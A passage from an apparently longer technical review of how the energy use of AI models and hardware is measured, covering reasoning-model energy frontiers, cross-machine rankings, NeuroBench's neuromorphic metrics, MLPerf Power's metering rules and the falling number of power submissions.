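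The models used very different amounts of extra energy to gain each point. When the cap doubled for the last time, Nemotron-3.5-Lightning used 1 Wh for each additional point on AIME, and GLM-5.3-Flash used 239 Wh. On LiveCodeBench, the figures were 5 Wh and 1,869 Wh.

The energy per token also rose by a factor of 2.0 to 4.9 between the first 8K tokens of an answer and the last 8K. As the caches grew and filled the memory, the number of answers in progress fell to between 19 and 37 per cent of its initial level. Throughput fell to between 19 and 46 per cent, but the GPUs still drew 78 to 94 per cent of their earlier power. At 94 per cent of the power and 19 per cent of the throughput, each token takes 4.9 times as much energy. Multiplying an average energy per token by a larger number of tokens would therefore underestimate the energy used on a hard problem.

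Yang and Armour also calculated how each configuration would score if its unfinished answers were right as often as its finished ones. Four Qwen configurations that lost the most from thinking, with 25 to 62 per cent of their answers cut off, would then score 78 to 88. The assumption is generous, because models tend to write longest on the questions they find hardest. Even so, all the non-thinking configurations on the original frontiers stay there, and several thinking configurations join them.

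### The same models on four machines

The 96 GB group ran on four machines, so Yang and Armour could check whether a ranking from one machine holds on the others. The table gives the energy used by the same configurations, relative to the RTX PRO 6000. Some entries are ranges because the ratio depends on the number format.

| Machine | GPU energy | Energy including the rest of the package or module |
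|---|---|---|
| GB10 (desktop computer) | 0.53–0.62 | 1.03 |
| GH200 (server chip) | 0.61–0.77 | 0.73 |
| Two RTX A6000 cards | 1.9–2.2 | Not applicable |

The GB10 drew much less power than the RTX PRO 6000 but took much longer. The GH200 and the A6000 pair differed from the RTX PRO 6000 mainly in running time. The GB10's lead disappears when its memory and processor are included (see the earlier section on power sensors), so some of the difference between machines comes from what their meters cover.

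The order of the models barely changed between machines. Each machine's ranking had a rank correlation of 0.99 with the ranking on the RTX PRO 6000, and the frontier's membership differed by at most one model. If all 47 configurations in this group were ranked, a correlation of 0.99 would mean that a typical configuration moved about two places. This stability is plausible because the models differed in energy use by far more than the machines did, and a faster machine speeds up every model to a similar degree.

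The result covers a narrow set of conditions. All four machines use Nvidia chips, run the same version of vLLM, serve a full queue and offer the models about 96 GB of memory. Differences in memory are one of the strongest reasons for the order to change, and this comparison excludes them. In the Michigan tests, adding a second H100 greatly cut the energy GPT OSS 120B used per token, because it made room for the model's caches. A smaller model would have gained much less from the second chip, so the order of the two models could have differed between one chip and two.

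Software can also affect models differently on different machines. Chakrabarti and colleagues stored model weights in a four-bit format, which made Qwen3-4B 54 per cent faster on an RTX 3070 but 48 per cent slower on an RTX A5000, a card of the same Nvidia generation. They attribute the difference to the program that handles the format, which lacks its fastest code paths on professional cards. Switching from a basic software library to vLLM made every model they tested faster on the A5000, but on the Jetson it slowed every model with 2 billion parameters or more, one by a factor of 2.8. These tests sent one request at a time. The results suggest that the 0.99 depends on good kernels for every machine in the comparison.

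### The fastest machine is not always the most frugal

HoliBench also compares devices, and ranking them by speed gives the opposite order to ranking them by energy. The image-reading model PaliGemma-3B took 0.15 seconds per answer on the A5000 and 0.39 on the Jetson. The Jetson used less than half the energy, because it drew about 38 watts above its idle power, compared with 208 for the A5000. The rankings were also reversed for all four image-reading models. As explained earlier, the two power readings cover different parts, so the size of the energy gap is uncertain.

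Khatib and colleagues at the University of Cyprus found the same reversal when they compared a Jetson with a server containing an Nvidia T4. The server's GPU was faster, but the Jetson used less energy. Their measurements were also mismatched, but in the opposite direction. A meter at the wall socket measured the whole Jetson, while the server's figure covered only the GPU and the processor package, so the Jetson's true advantage is probably larger than the one they measured. Their workload was 1,531 multiple-choice questions, each needing a single-option answer, and they do not claim that the ranking would hold with many users at once.

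A full queue of requests would probably help the server most. During single requests, the T4 and the A5000 have spare arithmetic capacity that larger batches would use. The GB10, a small low-power machine that Yang and Armour tested, had no clear advantage over a 600-watt card under saturated load once the energy use of its whole package was counted. Load may therefore affect the comparison between large and small machines much more than the comparison between models.

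*Intelligence Per Watt*, a project from Stanford's Hazy Research group, combines quality and energy in a single number, Intelligence Per Joule, which is accuracy divided by the average energy per query in joules. Its 2025 study covered more than 20 models on eight accelerators, twice as many accelerators as Yang and Armour used to compare a common set of models. Most of its tests ran at batch size 1, so the ranking may not hold on a busy server.

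Dividing accuracy by energy also favours models that use little energy but are often wrong. A model that answers 20 per cent of questions correctly at 1 joule each gets 0.20, while one that answers 80 per cent correctly at 10 joules each gets only 0.08. Yang and Armour avoid this problem by keeping score and energy separate and reporting the frontier.

They also report energy per correct answer, which has the same weakness in a milder form. Among the 29 configurations that solved at least 80 per cent of the AIME problems, a correct answer took from 1.5 to 50 Wh. The accuracy threshold excludes weak models, but the configurations ran on different machines, so the 33-fold range reflects differences in both models and hardware.

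### Fixed conditions or realistic load

The case for the AI Energy Score's method is that its results are repeatable. With one request in progress, the energy per token depends little on the workload. Yang and Armour tested seven configurations on the eight-H100 server, and each one's energy per token differed by at most 8 per cent between AIME 2026 and LiveCodeBench. On a full server, energy per token also depends on the length of the answers and on how the software forms its batches. Fixed conditions let a team add a model months later without retesting the old ones. They also suit companies that keep their weights secret, which can run a sealed software package from Hugging Face in private and then upload the logs. So far companies have submitted few of the most widely used models this way, and the December 2025 leaderboard includes none of those behind ChatGPT, Gemini or Claude.

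The disadvantage is that few people rent an H100 to answer one request at a time. In Yang and Armour's test, single requests used 6.6 times as much energy per token on average as the saturated runs, because throughput fell 11-fold and power only 1.5-fold. Oviedo and colleagues estimate that figures obtained outside production conditions can overstate the energy use of a large service by 4 to 20 times. SmolLM3-3B used 12.8 Wh per reasoning request on the AI Energy Score, while the Michigan group, using batches of 128, measured 0.6 Wh per science answer for Qwen 3 32B, which has about ten times as many parameters. The questions and chips also differed, but batch size probably accounts for much of the gap.

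Running requests one at a time, rather than on a busy server, raised energy use by a factor of 2.9 to 18.5 across the seven configurations and two benchmarks. Because the factor varies, measuring single requests can change the ranking of models as well as the measured level of energy use. Two models that use equal energy on a busy server could differ about sixfold when each handles one request at a time.

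Saturated load is not fully realistic either, because a real service runs smaller batches than Yang and Armour did and uses more energy per token. Their results also depend on the default batch limits of one version of vLLM. But a large service is still much closer to their conditions than to a batch size of 1, so its operator should prefer their ranking. For a robot or a laptop with one user, single requests on that device are the better test, provided the tester also reports the length and quality of the answers.

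Yang and Armour ran seven configurations both at batch size 1 and with a full queue, which is too few to compare the two rankings. Measuring a few dozen models both ways, on the same machine and with the same output caps, would show whether the simpler test at batch size 1 picks the right model for a busy service.

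## Brain-inspired chips and the NeuroBench rules

GPUs usually do the same amount of arithmetic whether the numbers are zero or not. Neuromorphic chips, which are inspired by the brain, skip most of the work for zeros, so they can use very little energy when most of a network is inactive. The amount of work they do depends on the data as well as the model, which makes them hard to compare with GPUs or with each other.

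NeuroBench is a set of tests and measuring rules for brain-inspired computing. Its 100 authors come from universities and companies such as Intel, Sony and the chip maker SynSense. *The neurobench framework for benchmarking neuromorphic computing algorithms and systems* (Yik, Van den Berghe and colleagues, 2025) divides it into two tracks. The algorithm track counts the memory and operations a model needs, independently of any chip. The system track measures time and energy on a real device.

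### Why FLOP counts misdescribe these chips

Many neuromorphic chips run spiking neural networks, in which each neuron keeps a running total. When a spike arrives over a connection, the neuron adds that connection's weight to its total. Once the total passes a threshold, the neuron sends a spike and resets. Barba Roque and Cruz (2025) explain in *Energy Aware Development of Neuromorphic Implantables* that a neuron uses very little energy while it neither receives nor sends spikes.

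An ordinary network multiplies each input by a weight and adds the result to a sum, a step called a multiply-accumulate (MAC). A spike always has the value 1, so the receiving neuron only has to add the weight, a step called an accumulate (AC). Most papers on large spiking networks take their energy figures from an old 45-nanometre chip process. *SpikeBill* (Oh and Lee, 2026) gives these figures as 4.6 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) for a MAC and 0.9 for an AC.

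A FLOP count based on layer sizes includes multiplications by zero that a neuromorphic chip skips, and it treats additions and multiplications alike. It also omits communication and memory access. The chip consists of many small cores, each with its own memory. For every spike, it sends a message to each core that holds a receiving neuron, and that core has to read the weights.

### What the algorithm track counts

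Each task has its own measure of quality, such as accuracy. The algorithm track reports it alongside these measures of cost:

| Metric | Definition |
|---|---|
| Footprint | Bytes needed for weights, neuron states and stored inputs |
| Connection sparsity | Share of weights that are zero |
| Activation sparsity | Average share of neurons with zero output |
| Dense operations | Operations needed if the hardware skips no zeros |
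| Effective MACs | Operations in which neither the weight nor the input is zero |
| Effective ACs | The same, for inputs that are only ever −1, 0 or 1 |
| Model execution rate | Runs per second needed to keep up with the data |

Suppose 100 inputs connect to 50 neurons, which takes 5,000 weights. If 40 per cent of the weights are zero and 10 per cent of the inputs carry a spike at any one step, the network needs 5,000 dense operations but only about

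*5,000 × 0.6 × 0.1 = 300 effective ACs*

One of the four baseline tasks is to predict the speed of a monkey's fingertip from electrodes in its brain, 250 times a second. The results for one of the two monkeys were:

| | Conventional network | Spiking network |
|---|---|---|
| Quality (R², where 1 is perfect) | 0.593 | 0.593 |
| Footprint (bytes) | 20,824 | 19,648 |
| Activation sparsity | 0.683 | 0.997 |
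| Dense operations | 4,704 | 4,900 |
| Effective operations | 3,836 MACs | 276 ACs |

The spiking network connects 96 electrode channels to 50 neurons, and those to two outputs. Its 276 additions imply that about 5.5 channels spike at a typical step, since each spike reaches all 50 neurons. Two thirds of the conventional network's neurons output zero, but it saves much less computation because batch normalisation, which rescales the values between layers, turns most of those zeros into other numbers.

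The spiking network needs 14 times fewer operations, and at the 45-nanometre figures each uses 5.1 times less energy, for an estimated 71-fold saving. But the count leaves out the work of updating the neurons. At every step, each of the 52 neurons multiplies its total by a constant slightly below one, so that old inputs fade, and adds the new input. These 52 MACs use 239 picojoules, compared with 248 for all the additions in the count, so including them halves the estimated saving to about 36-fold. Yik and colleagues acknowledge the omission and explain that the energy an update uses depends on the circuit. They also leave out the energy used to prepare the data.

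How often a network runs can reverse a comparison. In a test of recognising spoken words, the spiking network needed 365,000 ACs per run and the conventional one 7.85 million MACs. However, the spiking network runs 200 times for each second of sound and the conventional one runs once, so the spiking network needs 73 million ACs per second of sound. At the 45-nanometre figures, it would use 1.8 times as much energy as the conventional network. It was also less accurate, averaging 75 per cent as the models learned new words, compared with 89 per cent for the conventional network.

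On the other two tasks, the models that used fewer operations were also less accurate. A partly spiking model for detecting cars and pedestrians needed 38 billion effective operations, compared with 248 billion for the conventional one, but its precision score was 0.271, compared with 0.429. In forecasting a chaotic series, a sparse network with random connections used 4,370 effective MACs, compared with 60,300 for a standard recurrent network, and its error was slightly higher (14.8 against 13.4).

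### How the system track measures a device

Teams in the system track can choose their own models, because many neuromorphic chips work well only with models designed for them. Teams have to report power, which is optional in MLPerf, the main benchmark for conventional AI systems. They also have to include data preparation, such as turning sound into spikes, in their measurements. The devices range from tiny sensors to racks of chips, so NeuroBench does not prescribe one way to measure power. Each team instead documents which parts it measured and how, and an auditor may ask for changes.

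Timing starts only after the data have reached the device's memory, so the results can leave out a large amount of time or energy. In *A Spiking Sequence Generator for Polar Trajectories on Neuromorphic Hardware* (2026), the SpiNNaker2 chip simulated a network in less time and with less energy than a consumer CPU or GPU, but exchanging data with the chip used 10 to 100 times as much energy as exchanging data with the CPU or GPU.

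In the first system task, devices classify one-second recordings as coming from an airport, street, bus or park. The baselines compare SynSense's Xylo Audio 2 chip with an Arduino Nano 33 BLE, a small board with an ordinary microcontroller.

| | Arduino | Xylo |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy (%) | 79.6 | 79.9 |
| Time per recording (ms) | 45 | 84 |
| Power when idle (mW) | 79.4 | 0.351 |
| Power when active (mW) | 100.2 | 0.692 |
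| Energy above idle (mJ) | 0.934 | 0.028 |

The Xylo takes nearly twice as long as the Arduino but uses 33 times less energy above idle. The Arduino's figure, measured with a multimeter, covers the whole board, while the Xylo's covers only the chip. Subtracting idle power partly corrects for this, but it also removes the processor's steady draw, so the 33-fold figure may understate the Xylo's advantage in a device that listens all day. Yik and colleagues chose a microcontroller because an earlier audio benchmark had compared a neuromorphic chip with a server-class CPU, which they considered less fair.

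### The optimisation task

The other system task is quadratic unconstrained binary optimisation (QUBO), in which a solver sets each of *n* variables to 0 or 1 to minimise a quadratic function of them. In NeuroBench, the problem is to find the largest set of network nodes with no two directly connected. A phone company has a similar problem when it looks for transmitters that can share a frequency without interfering.

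The problems start at 10 nodes and grow past 1,000, and teams may go as large as their machines can handle. If 15 per cent of possible connections exist, a network of 1,000 nodes has about 75,000 connections, four times as many as one of 500. Each extra node also doubles the number of possible selections, so no solver can check them all in a large network. The benchmark gives every solver the same time and compares its answer with the best known one. If the best known set has 100 nodes and a solver finds 90, the gap is 10 per cent.

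In *Solving QUBO on the Loihi 2 Neuromorphic Processor* (2024), Pierro, Stratmann and colleagues ran the baselines at Intel, which makes Loihi 2. They used 105 problems of up to 1,000 nodes, with time limits from a millisecond to 1,000 seconds. They ran a parallel form of simulated annealing, which accepts some changes for the worse to avoid getting stuck, on Loihi 2. They ran ordinary simulated annealing and tabu search, which keeps a list of moves it may not repeat, on an Intel desktop CPU. Instruments on the Loihi 2 chip measured its processing and memory but not the computer that controls it, and Intel's SoC Watch software measured the CPU.

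| | Loihi 2 | CPU, simulated annealing | CPU, tabu search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average power (W) | 2.62 | 87.78 | 97.56 |

All the solvers ran for the same time, so the power ratio is also the energy ratio, and Loihi 2 used 37 times less energy than tabu search. With 10 milliseconds or less, Loihi 2 found usable answers to problems four times as large as tabu search could handle. With more time, the three solvers performed similarly. From 10 seconds upwards, tabu search gave the best answers and Loihi 2 the worst, but the differences were small.

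The 37-fold energy advantage is therefore for equal running time, not equal solution quality. Loihi 2 uses about 26 joules in 10 seconds, which the CPU uses in 0.27 seconds. If tabu search on the CPU does as well in 0.27 seconds as Loihi 2 does in 10, the advantage disappears. The NeuroBench paper proposes a later version of the task in which each solver runs until it reaches a set gap and the team reports the time and energy used. That would show whether Loihi 2 keeps its advantage at equal quality.

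Another weakness is that, for problems of 500 nodes or more, the best known answers came from a 600-second run of tabu search, one of the solvers in the comparison. Some solvers came closer to the best known answer at 1,000 nodes than at 500. Pierro and colleagues suspect this is because the best known answers at 1,000 nodes were further from the true optimum.

### How strong the conventional baselines are

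The CPU solvers used one core of a twelve-core processor, so the power reading probably includes much power that the search did not need. Running twelve searches at once and keeping the best answer would have used that power better. Pierro and colleagues reply that, in earlier unpublished tests, this tabu program was the fastest open-source CPU solver they found. They did not test a GPU, arguing that GPUs suit dense arithmetic and would leave much of their capacity idle on sparse problems. They acknowledge that they have not yet compared Loihi 2 with chips built for such optimisation, including Fujitsu's and D-Wave's.

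The argument about GPUs is plausible but untested here, because NeuroBench's published system baselines include no GPU. A 2018 result also suggests caution. James Knight and Thomas Nowotny, who later became NeuroBench authors, reported that GPUs were faster and used less energy than neuromorphic systems when simulating a densely connected model of the cortex. *From RISC-V Cores to Neuromorphic Arrays* (2025), a tutorial on designing neuromorphic chips, cites their paper.

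### Do the counts predict time and energy?

The NeuroBench baselines cannot answer this question because the two tracks have different tasks and no model appears in both. According to the NeuroBench paper, the algorithm track's measures "do not explicitly correlate" with time or energy on a device but are useful for early comparisons.

NeuroBench's lead author then tested such measures on real chips. In *Modeling and Optimizing Performance Bottlenecks for Neuromorphic Accelerators*, Yik, Gallego Gomez and colleagues (2025) ran networks with controlled sparsity on Intel's Loihi 2, BrainChip's AKD1000 and SynSense's Speck. On the first two, every core must finish its step before any core can start the next. Suppose two networks each need 1,000 effective operations on four cores. One gives each core 250, and the other gives 700 to one core and 100 to each of the rest. They get the same score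 in the algorithm track, but the second takes 2.8 times as long if these operations determine the step time.

The measurements support this. When all layers were equally sparse, time and energy fell in proportion to activation sparsity, but this was no longer true when some layers were much sparser than others. On Loihi 2, the number of operations on the busiest core predicted time far better than activation sparsity did, until time reached a minimum set by the work of updating neurons. Evening out the load across cores made PilotNet, a network that steers a car from video, 2.2 times as fast, even though the number of messages fell only by a factor of 1.24.

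Connection sparsity was a poor predictor of speed and energy use for image-processing networks. On the AKD1000 and Loihi 2, setting 90 per cent of such a network's weights to zero did not make it faster and saved only a little energy, although it would cut effective operations about tenfold. By default, Loihi 2 stores these weights in a format that keeps the zeros. A format that leaves them out takes extra work to decode, and for PilotNet it saved time only once about 70 per cent of the weights were zero.

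These results are for single chips running on data that the researchers had already loaded. They give time and energy relative to each chip's own baseline, so they can't be used to rank the three chips.

Converting the counts into joules adds another error. Oh and Lee surveyed 17 papers from 2023 to 2026 on large spiking models and found that 13 estimated energy from operation counts in this way, while none measured it on a neuromorphic chip. *Neuromorphic Decoding and Dynamical Image Reconstruction* (2026), which was not in the survey, uses the same method. It reports a roughly 70-fold energy saving, from 13.6 times fewer operations and 5.1 times less energy per operation, and notes that the estimate leaves out memory traffic.

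Oh and Lee built a simulator to estimate the energy that the method misses. In the simulation, three published spiking models used at least 10 to 26 times as much energy on Loihi 2 as was reported for them, mainly because each addition requires reading a weight from memory, which uses about 26 times as much energy as the addition. The conventional networks in such comparisons also read weights from memory, so including these reads could change the energy ratio between the two kinds of network in either direction. The simulated figures are uncertain because the simulator's energy values for Loihi 2 are based on one published measurement, and with those values it underestimated the energy of another published workload by a factor of 11 to 22.

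Barba Roque and Cruz reviewed 13 energy measures for medical implants and found that operation counts are easy to obtain but reflect real energy use poorly. A developer whose count rises after a change can still reasonably expect higher consumption, but the count does not show whether the model can run on the implant's battery. Their review also describes a later extension of NeuroBench that adds memory accesses, estimated as four for every MAC and three for every AC. Because these estimates are calculated directly from the operation counts, they do not reflect differences in how chips store weights.

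### Large models

NeuroBench's baseline models are small. The largest, the conventional object detector, is 91 megabytes, about one seven-hundredth the size of Qwen 3 32B. The first version of the benchmark also has no text-generation task to which a laboratory could submit a large language model, even though researchers have published work on language models for both SpiNNaker2 and Loihi 2.

The algorithm track's measures would also work less well for larger models. According to Yik, Gallego Gomez and their co-authors, doubling the width of a fully connected network that already fills its cores takes four times as many cores and effective operations, but eight times as many messages. Messages, which the track does not count, can then become the bottleneck. A chip can also run out of storage for connections before it runs out of room for neurons. Loihi 2 has room for about a million neurons,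 but a single chip holds QUBO problems of only about 4,000 variables. *Small-scale neural simulation of Caenorhabditis elegans on Loihi-2 using NeuroML2Loihi* (2026), which models a worm's nervous system, likewise found that the hardware a network needs depends on its connections as well as its neurons.

The large spiking models that Oh and Lee simulated need between 13 and 1,406 chips. A simpler energy estimate multiplies event counts by the energy of each event and adds the static power of the fewest chips that could hold the model. For a language model, this estimate came within 4 per cent of the full simulation. For an image model that needs many copies of its weights, and therefore 16 times as many chips, it gave half the simulated energy.

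## MLPerf Power: metering the whole machine

NeuroBench lets each team choose how to measure power as long as it documents the method, whereas MLCommons, the industry consortium behind the MLPerf benchmarks, prescribes the method. For most machines, MLCommons requires a certified meter at the wall socket, so the result includes the power used by the fans, power supplies and host processor, which a graphics card's own sensor doesn't measure.

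### The MLPerf rules

MLPerf began in 2018 and has separate tests for training models and for running them. Companies and universities run the tests themselves and submit the results, which reviewers check before MLCommons publishes them.

In each inference test, MLCommons fixes the model, the dataset and a minimum accuracy. A standard program, the load generator, sends requests in one of four patterns, called scenarios, as MLCommons' *Benchmark Suite Results* explains. The offline and server scenarios matter most for data centres. AIwire (2025) describes the first as a test of throughput and the second as a test with a limit on latency, as a chatbot would need.

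In the closed division, every submitter runs the same model but may rewrite the software that runs it. In the open division, submitters may change or retrain the model, so results in that division are not directly comparable. Each entry also has an availability label. Customers can already buy or rent an "available" system, a "preview" system must qualify as available by the next round, and all other entries are experimental or internal.

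Submitters have been able to add power measurements to their inference results since 2021.

### Measuring a server

Tschand, Rajan and colleagues (2024), in *MLPerf Power*, set out the method, which engineers from more than 20 organisations developed. They presented the paper at HPCA, a computer architecture conference, in 2025. The procedure for a server has five steps:

1. The tester connects the server to a power analyser approved by SPEC, a standards body for computer benchmarks.
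2. A separate computer, called the Director, synchronises its clock with the server's.
3. A trial run finds the highest current and voltage that the workload needs. The tester fixes the analyser's range to match, which makes the later readings more accurate.
4. The Director tells the server to start the load generator and records the analyser's readings with the time of each. Meanwhile, the server logs when each phase of the test starts and ends.
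5. The tester matches the two logs and keeps only the readings from the time when the model was processing requests. This period has to last at least 60 seconds, so a shorter test runs in a loop.

The result is an average power, from which the tester calculates

*efficiency = samples per second ÷ watts = samples per joule*

A sample is one input, such as an image or a question. Cutress (2021), in *MLPerf Inference v1.0*, describes a server that answered 1,777.9 queries per second while drawing 598 watts. That is about 3 queries per joule, or a third of a joule per query.

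The external meter avoids the timing and scale errors of on-chip sensors. But one average for the whole test cannot separate prefill from decode, so it does not show why one machine used less energy than another.

### From milliwatts to megawatts

The smallest device in the MLPerf results draws 5.64 milliwatts and the largest training system with a power result drew up to 500 kilowatts, a range that no single instrument covers.

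| | Instrument | How the tester finds the start and end | Parts included |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tiny devices | Micro-power instrument | The device switches a pin on and off | Whole device |
| Inference, from small computers to servers | SPEC-approved analyser | Synchronised clocks and logs | Whole machine |
| Training clusters | The servers' own power readings, with estimates for some network switches | Start and stop lines in the log | Servers and network |

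Wall meters are less accurate for small machines, because power adapters rated below 75 watts draw current in sharp peaks. The meters also count power used by parts that the tester cannot switch off, such as a Wi-Fi transmitter. A tiny device can draw some of its power through its data cable, which would make it look more efficient than it is. Testers therefore place an electrically isolated board between the device and the computer that controls it.

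Putting a meter on every server is impractical in a cluster of more than 10,000 GPUs, so submitters use the power readings built into their servers and have to document how accurate these are. If a building measures power only at the distribution unit, which supplies several servers, a submitter may use that reading as long as every server on the unit is working on the test. If the network switches have no sensors, the submitter may estimate their power and explain how. MLCommons' software then adds up the energy that all the servers and switches use between the start and the end of training.

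The power results for training therefore depend on sensors that differ between submitters, which the wall meter was meant to avoid. These results also leave out the largest systems. Tschand and colleagues estimate that some training entries without power results draw around 10 megawatts, 20 times as much as the largest system with a power result.

The measurements also leave out some of the power used for cooling. Fans inside an air-cooled server count towards its power. Pumps and chillers elsewhere in the building do much of the cooling for a liquid-cooled server, and Tschand and colleagues write that it is hard to work out how much of that equipment's power to attribute to the test. If fans used 10 per cent of an air-cooled server's power, an otherwise identical liquid-cooled server would appear to use 10 per cent less, even if its share of the pumps used the same amount. Tschand and colleagues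 also decided against multiplying results by power usage effectiveness (PUE), the ratio of a data centre's total energy to the energy its computers use. PUE describes the building rather than the AI system, and they had no practical way to check each submitter's figure.

### Findings from 1,841 results

The paper analyses 1,841 results from 60 systems. Of the results, 792 are for small computers at the "edge" of the network, 590 for data-centre inference, 447 for tiny devices and only 12 for training.

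The energy efficiency of two language models, GPT-J and Llama 2 70B, rose more than a hundredfold in about a year. Efficiency rose by a factor of 79 to more than 1,000 on tiny devices, depending on the task, and up to fourfold on edge devices. Gains on edge and tiny devices have levelled off over the last three versions of the tests.

Most of the rise for the language models probably comes from newer chips and from poorly tuned early entries, because better software alone cannot explain a hundredfold gain. Tschand and colleagues compared data-centre entries that used identical hardware in successive rounds. Efficiency improved in 89 per cent of cases but by more than 50 per cent in only 18 per cent. Two rounds of 50 per cent gains would multiply efficiency by only 2.25.

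The extra energy needed for higher accuracy has fallen sharply. Some MLPerf tests have two accuracy targets, 99 and 99.9 per cent of the score that the original model reaches at full precision. If the original scores 90 points, the targets are 89.1 and 89.91. For BERT, an older language model, systems that met the stricter target once used about twice as much energy per answer as those that met the looser one. In newer entries they use roughly 18 per cent more.

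MLCommons (2025) believes that its published results pushed companies to close this gap. The paper gives a simpler explanation. One-byte whole numbers were accurate enough for the 99 per cent target but not for the 99.9 per cent target, so submitters had to use a two-byte format until new chips supported FP8. Companies would have had good reason to adopt FP8 even without the benchmark, because it also makes their chips faster.

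In the training tests, submitters fine-tuned Llama 2 70B on systems of three sizes, adjusting the already trained model with a small set of added weights. Larger systems finished sooner but used more energy in total. If the work had divided perfectly, doubling the number of accelerators would have halved the time and left energy use unchanged. Instead, as in the Michigan group's inference tests, the accelerators in larger systems spent more time exchanging data and each had less to do. Here, the network between them needed power as well.

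Suppose 8 accelerators take 30 minutes and 16 take 18 minutes. The larger system takes 40 per cent less time but uses 4.8 accelerator-hours instead of 4, so at equal power per accelerator it uses 20 per cent more energy, before counting any extra switches. The MLPerf evidence covers only one kind of training on one model, and pre-training a model from scratch could scale better or worse.

The comparison between models also depends on the unit of work. Llama 2 70B used 111.4 joules per answer, 4.2 times as much as GPT-J, although it has 11.7 times as many parameters. Tschand and colleagues estimate that a typical answer is 292 tokens for Llama 2 and 69 for GPT-J, so both used about 0.38 joules per output token. Neither comparison isolates the effect of model size. GPT-J's task was to summarise news articles, so much of its energy probably went on processing long prompts, which the count of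 output tokens leaves out.

### What the rules leave to the submitter

In the closed division, power results for the same test use the same model, data, accuracy target and request pattern, and the meters cover the whole machine. Submitters also publish their settings and logs. This removes most of the differences that made earlier comparisons in this field unreliable, but submitters still choose their software settings, the size of their system and whether to enter.

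A submitter can tune a machine for speed or for efficiency. In one case, the same system ran an image-recognition test in four successive rounds and became 1.48 times as efficient, partly because its owner accepted slightly lower speed. Tuning can also change speed by much more. NVIDIA (2026) reports that its GB300 system with 72 GPUs generated up to 2.7 times as many tokens on the DeepSeek-R1 test in April 2026 as it had six months earlier. NVIDIA also reports, in *MLPerf Benchmarks*, that better software then added up to 1.6 times more performance by September. A buyer who runs the same machine with standard settings may get much lower speed or efficiency.

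NVIDIA also says that the 2.7-fold gain came from the same "power footprint". MLCommons validates only measurements of the full system's power, not other references to power such as a chip's rated limit. A machine that generates 2.7 times as many tokens may draw more power and stay within its rating, so the gain in tokens per joule could be less than 2.7-fold.

Submitters also choose how many chips to enter. In September 2026, according to HardverFokusz.hu's *MLPerf Inference v6.1* (2026), AMD led the DeepSeek-R1 test with a cluster of 512 GPUs, while NVIDIA entered systems of 288. Because the ranking uses total speed, it does not show whose chip is faster. Dividing results by the number of chips may be reasonably fair for inference, since NVIDIA reports that four racks working together lost only about 1 per cent of their combined speed. For training, dividing does not remove the effect of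 size, because training the same model takes more energy with more accelerators.

A company can run the tests privately and publish only the results that favour it, so a missing entry may mean a poor result, an unfinished product or a lack of interest. Kim, in *Nvidia Wins MLPerf AI Inference Benchmarks While Google Is a No-Show Again*, notes that Google did not enter its newest chip, Ironwood, in April 2026. AMD had no DeepSeek-R1 result in that round, but told Kim's publication that it intended to submit one, and did so in September. Rißka, in *MLPerf Inference v6.1*, reports that AMD left its new MI400 series out of the September round, while NVIDIA entered its new Vera Rubin system as a preview.

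### The decline in power submissions

Far fewer organisations submit power results than a few years ago.

| Round | Power results |
|---|---|
| April 2021 | 864 results |
| September 2022 | 2,400 results |
| April 2023 | Nearly half of submitters |
| August 2024 | 31 results from three systems |
| September 2025 | Two submissions |
| April 2026 | None mentioned in the announcement |
| September 2026 | No energy figures in the release |

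The figures for the first two rounds come from MLCommons (2021) and Business Wire (2022), and those for the next two from MLCommons (2023) and MLCommons' announcement in August 2024. They count different things, so they cannot be plotted as one series. The 2,400 results from a single round exceed the 1,841 in the paper, which covers several years. Cutress reports that most of the first round's power data came from one company, Krai, so the early totals also overstate how many organisations took part. But the fall from nearly half of submitters in 2023 to two entries in 2025 is too large for differences in counting to explain.

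MLPerf Inference v5.1 had 27 submitters in September 2025, a record at the time, according to insideHPC's *MLCommons Releases MLPerf Inference v5.1 Benchmark Results* (2025). Only Lenovo, with a data-centre system, and GATEOverflow, with an edge system, submitted power results.

MLCommons' announcements for the 2026 rounds do not give the number of power entries. Kanter (2026), who founded and leads MLPerf, names the April round's 24 submitters and new tests in *Congratulations to MLPerf Inference v6.0* but does not mention power. Digital Matters' *MLPerf Inference v6.1* (2026) reports that the release for the September round, which had 30 submitters, includes no energy figures. The results tables could still contain a few power entries, but a large number is unlikely because MLCommons drew attention to only two in 2025.

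Tschand and colleagues describe several obstacles to measuring power. Detailed power data could reveal how a cloud company's network is laid out, which these companies often want to keep from competitors. Shared buildings may have no meter for a single system, and a reading for a group of servers may include idle machines or other customers' work. These problems mainly affect clouds and large clusters, and they existed in 2023, when nearly half of submitters still measured power.

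Larger entries may explain part of the decline. One analyser is enough for a single server, but a system of 72 or 288 GPUs needs several, or a facility that already meters its racks. Commercial incentives probably matter too. Power measurement is optional, most attention goes to speed, and the settings that save the most energy can make a machine slower. Companies still advertise efficiency, though. Koparkar (2026), in *NVIDIA Sweeps MLPerf Training and Endpoints as Vera Rubin Debuts*, reports a more than tenfold gain in throughput per watt on MLPerf Endpoints, a newer MLCommons benchmark.

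MLCommons has responded by asking for more entries. Kanter thanked the two power submitters in September 2025 and invited others to join. Earlier that year, Tschand said that the roughly 1,800 existing results were enough for initial qualitative insights, and that ten times as many would support more specific design advice. The number of entries has fallen so far. The only two power entries in September 2025 were in different categories, so buyers could not use that round to compare the measured energy use of two data-centre systems.

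## Comparing AI chips under load: InferenceX and MLPerf Endpoints

A wall meter measures the power a machine uses during a test, but the submitter still decides how many users the machine serves. InferenceX and MLPerf Endpoints, two newer benchmarks for language models, run each system at many loads and publish the results as a curve.

### Total speed and speed per user

Nexithon Technologies' *Inference Benchmarks Are Incomparable. Goodput Is the Fix* (2026) reports two results for NVIDIA's new Vera Rubin NVL72, a rack of 72 GPUs connected by fast links.

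| | 5 requests at once | 1,536 requests at once |
|---|---|---|
| Total output (tokens per second) | 804 | 48,929 |
| Output per request (tokens per second) | 160.9 | 31.9 |
| 90th-percentile time to first token (seconds) | 0.2 | 9.2 |

The last row gives the time within which 90 per cent of requests received their first token. At the heavier load, the system produces 61 times as many tokens in total, but each user's text arrives at a fifth of the speed and after a much longer wait. NVIDIA could truthfully advertise either 48,929 tokens per second in total or 160.9 per user, but the system cannot deliver both at once.

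The gap between two machines also changes with the load. Each machine has a top speed for a single user, and near that speed it can serve only a few requests at once, so its total output is small. Suppose an older machine tops out at 100 tokens per second per user and a newer one at 200. The newer machine's total output might be three times the older one's when each user receives 20 tokens per second, and thirty times at 95. The older machine cannot reach 101. A vendor looking for the largest ratio will find it just below the older machine's top speed. Among real chips, the H200's lead over the H100 on Llama 3.3 70B also widened as the speed per user rose.

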